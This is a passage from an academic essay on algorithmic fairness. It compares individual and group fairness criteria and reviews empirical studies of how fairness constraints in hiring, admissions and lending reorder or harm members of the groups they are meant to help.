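The fold reverses the order between a and b. It never moves two scores further apart, so if the original scores satisfy the condition, the folded ones do too. Suppose the employer starts with the lottery in which each person's chance equals their score, and folds it between 0.4 and 0.6. Applicants who score 0.4 keep their 40 per cent chance, but the short-haired woman's chance falls from 60 to 20 per cent. An employer who places the fold where one group's scores are concentrated can favour that group's weaker members over its stronger ones. Dwork and colleagues used this kind of sabotage as an argument against demographic parity.

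Räz suggests requiring rules to preserve the order of the scores as well. Joseph and colleagues' merit criterion already forbids the fold, and an employer could adopt it alongside the similarity condition. Fleisher worries that oppression affects who has merit, so a rule that rewards merit may reproduce the bias it was supposed to remove.

Fleisher also argues that the condition is circular as a definition, because choosing a metric already requires judgments about what is fair. In one example, a university's software learns from past decisions to prefer white applicants. Its predictions of success are accurate, because racism on campus and in the job market holds black students back. In another, a university adds points to black applicants' test scores, so that a black applicant with 1250 counts as similar to a white applicant with 1400. Each university treats similar applicants similarly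 under some metric. To choose between these metrics, a designer must first make a moral judgment about when it is fair to consider race.

Räz describes the extreme case of this. If the recorded features identify each person uniquely, as fingerprints would, and the metric rates any two people as entirely different, then every possible rule satisfies the condition.

Defenders can reply that the condition is still useful for applying moral judgments once people have made them. Fleisher finds this reply promising. An employer may be sure that hair length is irrelevant to the job and still not know whether its software penalises short hair. Comparing similar applicants would show whether it does. Group criteria also depend on prior judgments about which groups to protect and which rates to equalise.

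The fold and the two uniform cases show that individual fairness is not sufficient for fairness, and the circularity argument shows that it cannot define fairness. None of them shows that a fair rule may treat similar people differently. Fleisher accepts this, and thinks that similar treatment is "at best" a necessary condition for fairness.

### Whether fairness requires similar treatment

Sharp cutoffs are a problem for the condition even if it is only necessary for fairness. Fleisher cites an argument by Johnson and Jordan that a legal version of the condition would forbid a minimum driving age. Two teenagers born a day apart are almost equally fit to drive, but for one day only one of them may drive. A defender could say that such limits sacrifice a little fairness for a clear rule. But if the limit is perfectly fair, fairness does not always require similar treatment for people who are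 merely similar. The argument doesn't extend to people who are the same in every relevant respect, like the short-haired woman and a long-haired woman with the same score.

Another of Fleisher's arguments is that for some decisions no accurate metric exists, because the values involved are incommensurable, meaning that they have no common scale. An admissions committee can't decide between Bridget, who has volunteered for charity, and Claire, who has won science competitions. They have the same grades and test scores. Claire retakes the SAT and gains 20 points, and the committee still can't decide, although it prefers the improved Claire to the original one. With A for an ideal applicant and C⁺ for the improved Claire, Fleisher translates these attitudes into distances:

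d(A, B) = d(A, C), d(A, B) = d(A, C⁺) and d(A, C⁺) < d(A, C).

No three numbers satisfy all of these. If admissions can nevertheless be fair, then fairness cannot require conformity to an accurate metric.

A defender might put little weight on the equalities, because being undecided between two people doesn't mean rating them exactly equal. The metric only limits how differently the committee may treat applicants. It could put Bridget at a distance of 0.115 from the ideal applicant, Claire at 0.12 and the improved Claire at 0.11. All three would then have chances within 12 percentage points of the ideal applicant's, but the committee wouldn't have to choose between them by those distances. One can also do without a metric. *Eliciting and Enforcing Subjective Individual Fairness*, an earlier version of the paper by Jung and colleagues, enforces people's judgments about particular pairs without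 assuming that they fit any metric.

Fleisher's remaining argument concerns metrics learned from human judges, who may share biases that they are unaware of. Suppose each judge's estimate of a distance is the true distance plus a shared bias β plus an independent error. Averaging n estimates shrinks the independent error in proportion to 1/√n but leaves β unchanged. An unfair rule can therefore pass a test based on a biased metric, and a fair rule can fail it. This is a reason not to make any learned metric the sole test of fairness, but not a reason to reject the principle of similar treatment. Fleisher recommends using group criteria as well, since some biases are visible only in aggregate results, and concedes that all moral reasoning relies on fallible human judgment.

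Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, argues that Dwork's condition is not a genuine requirement of fairness. Eva's example is software that predicts who will like the next James Bond film. Applying the condition requires knowing which viewers are similar. Viewers might count as similar if they share the features that predict liking the film, but finding those features takes a second algorithm, and someone has to check that it is fair too. Checking it with the same condition requires another similarity metric, and so on without end. Checking it with a different criterion raises the question of why that criterion isn't enough for the first algorithm. Several models may also predict equally well from different features, and each would produce a different metric.

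Comparing groups is easier. Two groups of viewers are similar to the extent that similar shares of them like the film. Eva therefore prefers a group criterion called **base rate tracking**. A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the outcome, and the criterion requires

(average score in a) − (average score in b) = (base rate in a) − (base rate in b).

This requirement is that the gap in scores equal the gap in base rates. The part that forbids a larger gap in scores is a group version of Dwork's condition.

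If the scores in the hiring example are accurate, 60 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women would do the job well. Base rate tracking, applied to people's chances of being hired, then requires a gap of 20 points between men and women. The ordinary rule fails because its gap is 40 points, and the parity rule fails because its gap is zero. The lottery that gives each person a chance equal to their score passes. If women are as able as men, the required gap is zero, and the parity rule passes. So Eva's criterion needs no similarity metric, but which rules satisfy it still depends on whether the records are right.

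Eva's regress is a serious objection to requiring a complete metric for every pair of people. But the short-haired woman's case requires only the judgment that hair length is irrelevant to the job. It follows that she and a long-haired woman with the same score should have the same chance.

### What group criteria miss

Eva concedes that base rate tracking can miss unfairness within a group. If an algorithm swaps the scores of a well-qualified woman and a poorly qualified one, the women's average score stays the same. Eva replies that other group criteria, such as equal error rates, would detect such swaps in realistic cases where they affect many people.

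The hiring example tests this reply. Separate cutoffs and the group-blind parity rule both hire half of each sex, but only the group-blind rule passes over higher-scoring women for lower-scoring ones. The table assumes the scores are accurate.

| Result (men / women) | Separate cutoffs | Group-blind parity |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that are wrong | 34% / 34% | 35.6% / 35.6% |
| Capable applicants hired | 63.3% / 70% | 62% / 68% |
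| Hires who do the job well | 76% / 56% | 74.4% / 54.4% |

Both rules have equal error rates for men and women. The group-blind rule looks slightly better on equal opportunity, with a gap of 6 points instead of 6.7. Hinsch, in *Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, proposes that a procedure is non-discriminatory if its predictions are equally reliable in every group. By that measure, the gap among the people hired is 20 points under both rules. The criteria don't show the difference between the rules because the group-blind rule misorders men as well as women, making the results worse for both by similar amounts.

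Ben-David and colleagues also point out that a small, fixed number of people is enough to prove that a rule violates an individual criterion, whatever the rule does to everyone else. The short-haired woman can point to herself and one long-haired woman with the same score. To show a violation of demographic parity, she would need the acceptance rates for whole groups. Ben-David and colleagues add that a useful individual criterion should identify who was mistreated. The merit criterion does this because it ranks the applicants, but under Dwork's original condition her rejection and the other woman's acceptance are equally at fault.

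### Being judged by the traits of a group

Someone might defend the short-haired woman without a formal criterion by saying that employers should treat people as individuals. *Differences that make a difference* describes a hypothetical ambitious young woman who has never considered leaving a job to raise children and asks a prospective employer not to judge her by her group. The short-haired woman's situation is odder, because the parity rule penalizes her for traits typical of men.

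Taken literally, the demand rules out all classifiers. Binns points out that individually fair software gives the same result to everyone with the same features, and so judges each applicant by earlier people who resembled them. Räz disagrees that individual fairness must work this way, because detailed enough features could distinguish every applicant. But the condition may then permit any result, as the fingerprint case shows. Liu and Liang (2020) describe a difficulty that also applies to human judgment, which is that evidence about one person depends on what is usually true of others. Calling someone "sweetie" is evidence of a relationship only because people usually reserve the word for partners. Similarly, years of experience are evidence of skill only because experienced people are usually skilled.

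Some philosophers therefore look for a right that permits generalisation. Annabelle Lever discusses the work of Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, who sees nothing obviously wrong with statistical discrimination, the use of group statistics to predict what a person will do. He thinks treating people as individuals means using all the relevant information that is reasonably available, including statistics. The group-blind rule falls short of this standard because it sets the woman's bar by how much she resembles men, even if her application states her sex. A group-aware rule would use that information.

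Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, also rejects the idea that the duty is to avoid generalising. For Eidelson, the duty is to respect people's autonomy, which includes giving proper weight to what they have made of their lives. Eidelson later argues, in *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, that inferences from race need not be disrespectful and that respect can even require them. The short-haired woman's experience partly reflects her own choices, and the parity rule discounts it because of her hair. It is less clear that this is disrespectful, since the employer may think highly of her and only want to balance its numbers.

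In *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, Beeghly doubts that any version of the idea of treating people as individuals can explain wrongful stereotyping. Each version either misses some wrongful cases or fails to explain why they are wrong. The short-haired woman can make her case without this idea, by pointing out that the employer hired women with the same or a lower score because their hair was longer.

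## How many people are affected

A group-blind parity rule may turn away only a handful of women like the short-haired applicant, or it may turn away a large share of the women whom the ordinary rule would have hired. Divol and Gaucher's theorems establish that some people must change places, but not how many. The most direct measure is the share of the disadvantaged group whom the ordinary rule accepts and the fairness rule rejects:

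P(Ŷ_old = 1, Ŷ_new = 0 | A = b).

In the hiring example, the harm affects 4 per cent of all women, or 13 per cent of the women the ordinary rule accepted. But the example's numbers are invented, so only real records can show how common the harm is.

A woman might also lose her place for reasons other than resembling men when an employer adopts a fairness rule. Retraining a classifier changes some decisions by chance. Some fairness methods choose people at random, and some close the gap between groups by accepting fewer people. Most published counts of people affected do not separate these causes.

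### Women who lost their places

Lipton and colleagues looked for the effect in the records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science at a large US university over 11 years. Faculty reviewers had marked each applicant as above or below the bar. Men's and women's admission rates were within 1 per cent of each other, which left no gap for a fairness rule to close, so the researchers created one by changing a quarter of the women's admissions to rejections. (The paper's text gives this figure, but its printed formula would change three quarters.)

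The researchers trained an ordinary classifier and a group-blind one, built with the method of Zafar and colleagues, on half of the applicants and tested both on the other half. Sex was hard to predict from the applicants' features. Given one man and one woman at random, a model trained to guess sex from country of origin, interests, test scores and similar features correctly identified the woman 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

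Among roughly 4,500 test applicants, the group-blind classifier rejected 43 people whom the ordinary classifier had admitted. Five of them were women, all with features more typical of male applicants. Most of the applicants whose outcomes changed had been close to the cutoff. The changes tended to favor applicants with features more typical of women over those with features more typical of men, and many of the people who gained admission were men.

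Five women out of 4,500 applicants is very few, but the fairness rule also achieved little. It raised the women's admission rate from 71.4 to 77.6 per cent of the men's, which was the most the method could achieve on these data. By the earlier analysis, a rule that reached full parity using such weak clues about sex would probably have turned away many more women. Separate cutoffs reached 78.3 per cent at the same accuracy, and nearly 100 per cent with a further loss of less than 1 per cent in accuracy.

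A count at close to full parity comes from Kim, Yu and Kim (2023), in *Within-Group Fairness*. On the standard set of US census income records, they trained one neural network simply to predict high earnings, and another under a constraint that brought the rates of positive predictions for men and women to within about 3 percentage points. Counting a positive prediction as acceptance, the constraint had these effects on the test data:

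| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by both networks | 466 | 1,863 |
| Lost a place | 13 | 945 |
| Gained a place | 350 | 86 |
| Rejected by both networks | 4,592 | 7,966 |

The women's acceptance rate rose from 9 to 15 per cent, and the men's fell from 26 to 18 per cent. The 13 women who lost their places were 2.7 per cent of the women the ordinary network had accepted, and 0.2 per cent of all the women. For each woman who lost a place, 27 others gained one, compared with six in the hiring example. The ratio may be higher because census features such as occupation and family relationship indicate sex better than hair length does in the hiring example, and this protects most women.

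Kim and colleagues summarise such tables with a measure of the changes that run against the direction of the correction:

W = max{ P(Ŷ_old = 1, Ŷ_new = 0 | A = b), P(Ŷ_old = 0, Ŷ_new = 1 | A = a) }.

W is either the share of the disadvantaged group who lose a place or the share of the advantaged group who gain one, whichever is larger. The share of the disadvantaged group who are harmed is therefore at most W. With neural networks, W was 0.8 per cent on the census records, 3.3 per cent on bank marketing data, 6.4 per cent on law students' bar exam results and 14.2 per cent on the COMPAS court records. The COMPAS figure comes from a classifier whose accuracy fell from 75.7 to 63.9 per cent under the constraint.

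The researchers then penalised W during training. On the census records, W fell from 0.8 to 0.3 per cent, and accuracy rose slightly, from 83.7 to 83.9 per cent. But the number of women who lost their places, the short-haired woman's problem, rose from 13 to 18. W improved only because the number of men who gained places fell from 86 to 28, and the men's share had been the larger of the two. Another version of the penalty, close to requiring no envy within a group, left 27 women without their places. These counts come from a single test set, so a difference of five women could easily be chance, but they provide no evidence that the penalty protected women.

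### Changes in the order within a group

Counting decisions at one cutoff can miss a lot of movement. A woman whose score drops from 0.9 to 0.6 keeps her job offer if the cutoff is 0.5, but loses it if the employer later raises the cutoff to 0.7. Goethals and colleagues therefore compared the whole ranking within each group before and after a fairness method. They applied seven methods from public software packages to five datasets and calculated Kendall's rank correlation:

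τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / (all pairs).

A value of 1 means that the order did not change, 0 that the new ranking is unrelated to the old one, and −1 that it is reversed. If there are no ties, the share of pairs that swapped order is (1 − τ)/2. The table gives the correlation within the protected group, the group the method was supposed to help.

| Method | US income (women) | COMPAS (African-American defendants) | Dutch occupations (women) | Bar exam (non-white students) | School maths (male students) |
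|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning fair representations | 0.00 | 0.15 | −0.01 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Disparate impact remover | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Meta fair classifier | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.85 | −0.87 | 0.84 |
| Three methods that adjust finished decisions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first two methods alter the data before training. Adversarial debiasing trains the classifier against a second model that predicts each person's group, and the meta fair classifier builds a chosen fairness criterion into training. On the US income data, the correlations of 0.78 and 0.73 mean that between 11 and 14 per cent of all pairs of women changed order. The men's rankings changed about as much, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.76. The disparate impact remover's correlation of 0.73 is surprising because its designers intended it to preserve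 the order within groups.

Per-group thresholds keep the order because they do not change the scores. Reject option classification reverses the classifier's least certain decisions. In this experiment, that amounts to setting a new cutoff for each group, so it also keeps the order. Equalized-odds post-processing, the remaining method in the bottom row, keeps the scores but changes decisions without regard to their order.

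The worst results in the table look more like malfunctions than typical effects of a fairness rule. The method called learning fair representations ranked women by predicted income no better than random. On the bar exam data, the meta fair classifier nearly reversed the ranking, and accuracy fell from 90 to 22 per cent. Goethals and colleagues ran every method on its default settings, and a careful employer would not have deployed either classifier.

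The moderate correlations show that many people's ranks changed, but not that the changes were mistakes. In the US income data, the original network ranked a high-earning woman above a lower-earning one 81.1 per cent of the time. Adversarial debiasing raised this to 83.4 per cent and the disparate impact remover to 82.4 per cent, so the new rankings predicted women's earnings slightly better overall. The original network was untuned, and a second network trained without any fairness rule would also have ranked people somewhat differently, so the correlations may overstate how much the fairness methods themselves changed the rankings.

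### Changes that depend on chance

Two classifiers can be equally accurate and equally close to parity and still accept different people. Researchers call this multiplicity. Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023), in *When mitigating bias is unfair*, measured how much of it fairness methods produce. On five datasets, they trained an ordinary network, applied several fairness methods tuned to reach similar accuracy and parity, and recorded whose decisions each method changed. On every dataset, fewer than 9 per cent of the people whose decision was changed by at least one method had it changed by all of them. For parity on credit card data, the figure was below 2 per cent. This is a strict test, because a person is excluded from the count if even one method leaves their decision unchanged.

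Even a single method may not affect the same people twice. Krco and colleagues ran each method ten times and recorded how many decisions changed in every run. On the census income data, the results for parity were:

| Method | Decisions changed, on average | Decisions changed in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Per-group thresholds | 8.6% | 8.5% |
| Reject option classification | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 11.6% | 4.2% |
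| Learning fair representations | 11.7% | 2.4% |
| Exponentiated gradient reduction | 18.9% | 0.1% |

The stable methods adjust the output of an already trained network, while the unstable ones train a new classifier each time. Krco and colleagues also cite a theoretical result by Long and colleagues that fairness constraints make multiplicity worse.

This instability differs from harm through resemblance. The best group-blind rule sets the short-haired woman's threshold according to her features, so she would lose her place whenever an employer found that rule. A woman rejected because of multiplicity might get the job if the employer retrained the classifier on the same data. She could also reasonably complain, but about arbitrariness, and giving the classifier her sex as an input would not necessarily fix that.

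The two effects are hard to separate in the data. Krco and colleagues found that marital status and education distinguished the women affected by one method from those affected by another, but the pattern did not hold when they retrained the classifiers. If resemblance to men had caused most of the changes, the same kinds of women would probably have lost each time.

They also counted changes that did not bring the groups closer together, which are the kinds of change W measures. On the census data, these made up more than 37 per cent of the changes under exponentiated gradient reduction, which adds a fairness constraint to training, and more than 15 per cent under learning fair representations. The share was 14 per cent in the hiring example and about 7 per cent in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. The 37 per cent figure comes from the least accurate method, which got 77 per cent of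 its predictions right, compared with 84 per cent for the ordinary network. Some of the changes may have been by-products of keeping the classifier accurate.

### Changes by lot

Equalized-odds post-processing deliberately randomizes some decisions. Suppose a lender's classifier approves 90 per cent of the men who would repay and 30 per cent of the men who would not, but only 60 and 20 per cent of the corresponding women. The lender can satisfy equalized odds by cancelling a third of the men's approvals at random, which lowers their rates to match the women's. Each approved man then has a one-in-three chance of losing his loan, whether he scored 0.99 or barely passed.

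In experiments by Goethals and colleagues, the method reversed randomly chosen rejections in the protected group and randomly chosen approvals in the other. A woman who narrowly missed the cutoff could stay rejected while a woman with a very low score got a loan. The rank correlation is still 1 because the method changes decisions without changing anyone's score. The lottery that Dwork and colleagues describe differs because it must give similar people similar chances.

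The short-haired woman could lose such a lottery, but her hair would not affect her chances. A lender could also avoid most of the randomness by first changing the decisions for people near the cutoff, if the scores allow it.

### Levelling down

An employer can close a gap by treating the advantaged group worse, without hiring anyone else from the disadvantaged group. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) call this levelling down, and Goethals and colleagues cite their finding that many fairness methods can leave every group worse off. Krco and colleagues observed a clear case in the census data:

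| Classifier | Men accepted | Women accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 27.9% | 8.8% |
| Reject option classification | 9.3% | 8.8% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 14.5% | 14.1% |
| Learning fair representations | 17.4% | 17.9% |

All three fairness methods came close to parity. Reject option classification eliminated two thirds of the men's acceptances with no gain for women as a group, while learning fair representations doubled the women's acceptance rate. A regulator who looked only at the ratio between the groups' acceptance rates would consider the three classifiers almost equally fair.

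The choice of method does not determine which of these outcomes an employer gets. When Goethals and colleagues applied reject option classification to the same census data, the overall acceptance rate rose from 24.7 to 39.3 per cent. Learning fair representations, which accepted the most people of any method in the table, accepted only 0.5 per cent in their experiment, so the gap between men's and women's acceptance rates was tiny. When Kim and colleagues trained for parity alone on the bank and law school data, both groups' rates rose or fell together.

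Levelling down can deprive many women of places, whether or not they resemble men. But an employer usually has a fixed number of jobs and would adjust the cutoffs until it filled them. Goethals and colleagues therefore recommend comparing fairness methods by how well they rank people within each group, and setting the cutoffs afterwards. Fixing the number of acceptances removes the effect of levelling down from the comparison but keeps the effect of any reordering within groups.

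### Inequality between and within groups

Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, measure the whole distribution of benefits with an index that economists use for incomes. Let bᵢ be the benefit that person i receives from a decision, n the number of people and μ the average benefit. One version of the index is

E = (1/2n) Σᵢ [(bᵢ/μ)² − 1].

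The inequality index is zero when everyone benefits equally, and it is the sum of a between-group part and a within-group part. The between-group part is the inequality that would remain if everyone received their own group's average benefit, and the within-group part is the rest.

In the hiring example, the index counts getting a job as a benefit of 1 and not getting one as 0. Under the ordinary rule, which accepts 70 per cent of the men and 30 per cent of the women, total inequality is 0.50, of which 0.08 is between the sexes and 0.42 within them. Parity reduces the between-group part to zero, but half of all applicants still get jobs, so the total stays at 0.50 and the within-group part rises to 0.50. Separate cutoffs and the group-blind rule both produce these figures, although only the group-blind rule passes over women for lower-scoring women. A rise in within-group inequality is therefore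 not evidence of the kind of harm the short-haired woman suffers.

Speicher and colleagues mostly use a measure of benefit that accounts for what people deserve, in which a person receives 1 for a correct decision, 2 for an undeserved acceptance and 0 for an undeserved rejection. They trained ordinary classifiers on COMPAS records and grouped the defendants by race and sex. With logistic regression, inequality between the groups never exceeded about 0.01, while total inequality reached about 0.6 at some cutoffs. On this measure, a rule that removed all inequality between the groups would leave nearly all of the unfairness in place. The comparison depends partly on the number of groups, though, and the between-group share grew when they also grouped people by age.

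They then trained classifiers under an increasingly strict group constraint, which equalised the rate at which white and non-white defendants who would not reoffend were labelled as likely to do so. As the constraint tightened, inequality among white defendants rose almost steadily, and over part of the range total inequality rose as well. So a group constraint can make the treatment of individuals more unequal overall. But the increase was among white defendants, the advantaged group in these data, so this is weak evidence about harm to members of the group that the constraint is meant to help.

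### Language models and changes of recorded sex or race

Recent work on language models also finds that group averages and individual treatment can move in different directions. In *Does Thinking Help Fairness?*, Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026) tested three open models released in 2025 that can write out their reasoning before answering. They took 5,000 records from each of three datasets, on income, reoffending and credit card default, and turned each record into a short description of a person. They made a copy of each description that changed only the person's sex or race, and asked the models for a yes-or-no prediction about both versions, with and without written reasoning.

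The gap between the groups' average predictions grew with reasoning in four of the nine combinations of model and dataset, shrank in four and barely changed in one. No change exceeded 3.5 percentage points. The share of people whose prediction depended on their stated sex or race rose in all nine, by 1.6 to 12.2 percentage points. Reasoning removed this dependence in 620 of about 41,400 pairs and created it in 3,508.

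Most of this did not show up in the averages because the new differences went both ways. In 1,638 of the 3,508 pairs, the model answered yes only for the male or white version, and in 1,870 only for the female or non-white version. For QwQ-32B on the income data, reasoning created 443 new differences and removed 152, but the gap between men and women shrank by 1.8 points. An auditor who checked only the gap would have concluded that reasoning made the model fairer.

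The experiment does not test harm through resemblance, because it changes only the protected attribute, whereas the short-haired woman loses out because of her other features. Pan and colleagues also told the models each person's sex or race and did not impose a fairness rule. A closer test would train or instruct a model to satisfy parity, withhold applicants' sex, and vary features that suggest it, such as hobbies or field of study.

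### Deployed systems

In all of these experiments, researchers applied the fairness rules to existing records of real applicants, defendants and census respondents, and nobody lost a job or a university place as a result. The experiments therefore provide no evidence of how many people have lost out in deployed systems because they resemble another group.

*Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a working system. A public college in Ontario uses commercial software to predict which new students will finish their programmes, and advisers decide whom to contact partly based on these predictions. The researchers could not test fairness methods on the vendor's model, so they built a replica from 168,550 of the college's student records and tried six methods that leave the model unchanged. They could not check whether the replica's predictions match the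 real system's.

The methods moved errors from one group to another without consistently reducing the disparities. Two of them favoured groups that were already better off, because the researchers' versions used a group's size to decide whether it was disadvantaged. If the software wrongly predicts that a struggling student will succeed, the student never appears on an adviser's list, and no one involved may notice the mistake. McConvey and colleagues compare errors across groups defined by age, sex and residency, so their results show which groups the errors affect, but not whether students lost support because they resembled members of another group.

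An organisation could investigate this before adopting a fairness rule. The tests that Krco and colleagues propose need only each person's old and new decisions, features and group membership, not access to the inner workings of either classifier. The organisation could train the new classifier several times and identify the women who lose their places in every run. If their features are more typical of men than those of the women who keep their places, their resemblance to men is the likely cause.

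## Whether changing the order within a group is a harm or a correction

Counts of women who lose their places are measured against the ordinary classifier's decisions. But if the ordinary classifier wrongly ranked a woman above other women, a fairness rule that moves her down corrects a mistake. How bias entered the records therefore matters, especially whether it affected all women alike.

### Bias that leaves the order intact

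Goethals and colleagues give each person two scores. The fair score, p(x), is the probability of the outcome in a world without bias. The recorded score, S(x), is the best possible prediction from the biased records. In their example, a model predicts high income from years of education. Men and women with equal education have the same fair score, but the women's recorded scores are 10 per cent lower. With a cutoff of 0.5, a man with a fair score of 0.54 passes, while a woman with the same fair score fails because her recorded score is 0.486. Lowering the women's cutoff to 0.45 corrects the error exactly. The bias multiplied every woman's score by 0.9, which left the order among women unchanged, so the remedy need not change it.

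Their theorem generalises this. Per-group thresholds on the recorded score can reproduce every optimal fair decision if and only if, within each group,

p(x) < p(x′) implies S(x) < S(x′).

An optimal fair decision accepts everyone above some cutoff on the fair score. Suppose the recorded scores put two women in the wrong order. A cutoff between their fair scores accepts only the better candidate, but any cutoff on the recorded scores that accepts her also accepts the weaker one. If the recorded scores put no two women in the wrong order, any cutoff on the fair score accepts the same women as some cutoff on the recorded score.

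Goethals and colleagues conclude that reordering a group makes sense only if bias has distorted the order inside it. Otherwise they see no practical reason to avoid per-group thresholds, unless the law forbids such thresholds or the decision-maker doesn't know people's groups. This gives the short-haired woman a strong case against losing her place to women with lower scores. She only has to show that the scores rank the women correctly, even if the scores themselves are inaccurate.

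Favier and Calders (2024) argue in *"Patriarchy Hurts Men Too." Does Your Model Agree?* that much of the field assumes, without saying so, that the records preserve the correct order within each group. For example, researchers often compare classifiers that are equally fair between groups and prefer the one that fits the records best. This makes sense only if the records are a good guide to who is better within each group. If they are, setting a separate threshold for each group is enough, and many of the more elaborate methods are unnecessary.

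### Bias that distorts the order

Favier and Calders also describe how the assumption can fail. In their example, a CV-screening model unfairly favours men. One man writes his CV in the first person and another in the third person, so that "he" appears throughout. The model may rank the second man higher merely because his sex is easier to detect. It could likewise penalise a woman more if her CV makes her sex more obvious.

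Suppose something similar happened in the hiring example, and past managers underrated women with long hair but judged short-haired women accurately. A long-haired woman with a recorded score of 0.4 then has a better than 40 per cent chance of doing the job well. As before, the two rules fill 80 places differently for every 1,000 women. Those places go to short-haired women under separate cutoffs, and to long-haired women with a recorded score of 0.4 under the group-blind parity rule. Of the 80 short-haired women, 40 would do the job well.

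| True chance of success for long-haired women at 0.4 | Capable women in the 80 places, separate cutoffs | Capable women in the 80 places, group-blind parity | Is the short-haired woman at 0.6 a better candidate than they are? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (no bias) | 40 | 32 | yes |
| 55% | 40 | 44 | yes |
| 70% | 40 | 56 | no |

In the last row, the group-blind rule hires the best 500 of the 1,000 women if long-haired women with higher recorded scores are at least as able and those at 0.2 have less than a 60 per cent chance of success. No single cutoff for women could do this. The short-haired woman would probably still do the job well, but she loses her place to stronger candidates, and the rule has corrected an error in the records. In the middle row, the rule picks a better group of women overall, but it still wrongs her.

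I don't take this as a defence of group-blind rules in general. They give long-haired men the same advantage, and if the men's scores are accurate, this results in 8 fewer capable hires per 1,000 men. A group-aware rule that used hair length only for women would avoid that loss. The group-blind rule also isn't based on evidence about which women the managers underrated. It favours long hair because more women than men have it, and given the same records, it would produce the same decisions even if the managers had been hardest on women with short hair.

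### Recovering from biased records

Fairness rules can also correct a classifier when the bias is between groups. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) study two kinds of bias, in which some capable members of the disadvantaged group are either missing from the records or labeled as unsuitable. They assume that the best possible classifier accepts the same share of both groups and is wrong equally often in each.

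Suppose that two thirds of the women whom the best classifier accepts would do the job well, but two thirds of all capable women are missing from the records. Only 40 per cent of the recorded women whom the best classifier would accept are then capable, so an ordinary classifier trained on these records rejects every woman. Equal opportunity prevents this, because a rule that rejects every woman would also have to reject every man, which would produce too many errors on the men's records. In this case, the most accurate rule that satisfies equal opportunity on the biased records is the best classifier for the true population, as long as women make up less than three quarters of that population. More generally, if the disadvantaged group is at most a third of the population and the best classifier errs less than 25 per cent of the time, equal opportunity recovers that classifier however severe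 either bias is.

Blum and Stangl state that demographic parity fails under both kinds of bias, but their argument works only when people are missing from the records. If half of the capable women are missing, the best classifier may accept half of the men but only a third of the recorded women, which demographic parity rules out. Mislabelling alone doesn't change who is in the records, so the best classifier still accepts equal shares of men and women. In their model, demographic parity then recovers that classifier under the same condition as equal opportunity does.

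These results support fairness rules as a remedy for bias, but they don't support changing the order among women. Blum and Stangl assume that the bias affects every capable woman with the same probability, which leaves that order correct. They also let the classifier use group membership, or features that reveal it.

### Fields of study and incentives

A parity rule may also reorder women in the wrong direction, for example by using field of study as the proxy and penalising women in machine learning. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* points out that these women work in the fields that most need diversity. If they also faced more obstacles than other women, their records underrate them the most, and the rule lowers their ranking further.

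The incentive objection is that such a rule gives women a reason to avoid male-dominated fields, which also reinforces the stereotype that they don't belong there. In the hiring example, a short-haired woman at 0.6 could get the job by growing her hair, which is a small change, but changing her field of study could alter her whole career. Separate cutoffs create no such incentive, because a woman faces the same cutoff whatever she studied.

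This is a prediction about behaviour, and the paper reports no data on whether students change fields in response to such a rule. Applicants would have to know which fields the rule favours, which may be hard because a group-blind rule can spread that preference over many weights.

### When acceptance does harm

So far, every comparison has counted acceptance as a gain. That is doubtful for loans, because a borrower who defaults can end up worse off than one whom the bank turned away. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, model a borrower's credit score as rising by 75 points after repayment and falling by 150 after a default. For someone who repays with probability ρ, the expected change is

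75ρ − 150(1 − ρ),

which is positive only if ρ is above two thirds.

If the hiring example were about loans of this kind, the short-haired women at 0.6 who lose their loans would avoid an average drop of 15 points in their scores. The long-haired women at 0.4 who gain loans would lose 60 points on average. Across all women, the average change would be zero under the ordinary rule, −12 points with separate cutoffs and −13.8 under group-blind parity. The parity requirement would therefore cause most of the damage, and the reordering little of it. But if the long-haired women's records understate their chance of repaying, and 70 per cent of them would repay, the loans would raise their scores by 7.5 points on average.

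Liu and colleagues simulated per-group thresholds using about 300,000 American credit scores from 2003. When the bank lost four times as much on a default as it earned on a repaid loan, demographic parity led it to lend so freely to Black borrowers that their average score fell. When that ratio was ten to one, the bank was more cautious and their average score did not fall. Equal opportunity avoided a fall in both cases, but in some populations it causes one, and in others it gives the disadvantaged group fewer loans than a bank with no fairness rule would. Liu and colleagues also show that both rules are less likely to do harm when the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's ability to repay.

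These results cover a single round of lending. *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019) simulates a longer period with the same kind of credit data and finds that demographic parity temporarily harms the advantaged group but eventually leaves both groups better off. The two simulations assume different dynamics, so their results may differ more because of modeling choices than because of how lending works.

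Regulators can also misjudge who benefits from a loan. *Protecting the Protected Group* (Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz, 2019) gives an example in which every borrower values a loan equally, but the regulator imposes equal opportunity, which counts only loans to people who will repay. The bank lends to two thirds of one group and one third of the other. But everyone in the second group who would repay already gets a loan, compared with six sevenths of those in the first. The bank can comply most cheaply by cutting lending to the second group from 33 to 29 per cent of its members, although that group already received loans at a lower rate.

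Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that if the regulator is right about which group is disadvantaged, no member of that group who would have received a loan without the fairness rule loses it because of the rule. This guarantee would protect the short-haired woman, but it depends on the bank using group membership openly. Their main model also assumes that borrowers with any given features benefit on average from a loan, which isn't true of the likely defaulters in the credit simulation.

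### Data that would separate harm from correction

An employer can't tell whether the new ranking is a harm or a correction by checking it against the old records. Goethals and colleagues acknowledge that their accuracy measures are reliable only if the recorded outcomes are free of bias. If managers labelled capable long-haired women as unsuitable, a ranking that corrects the error will look less accurate than one that repeats it.

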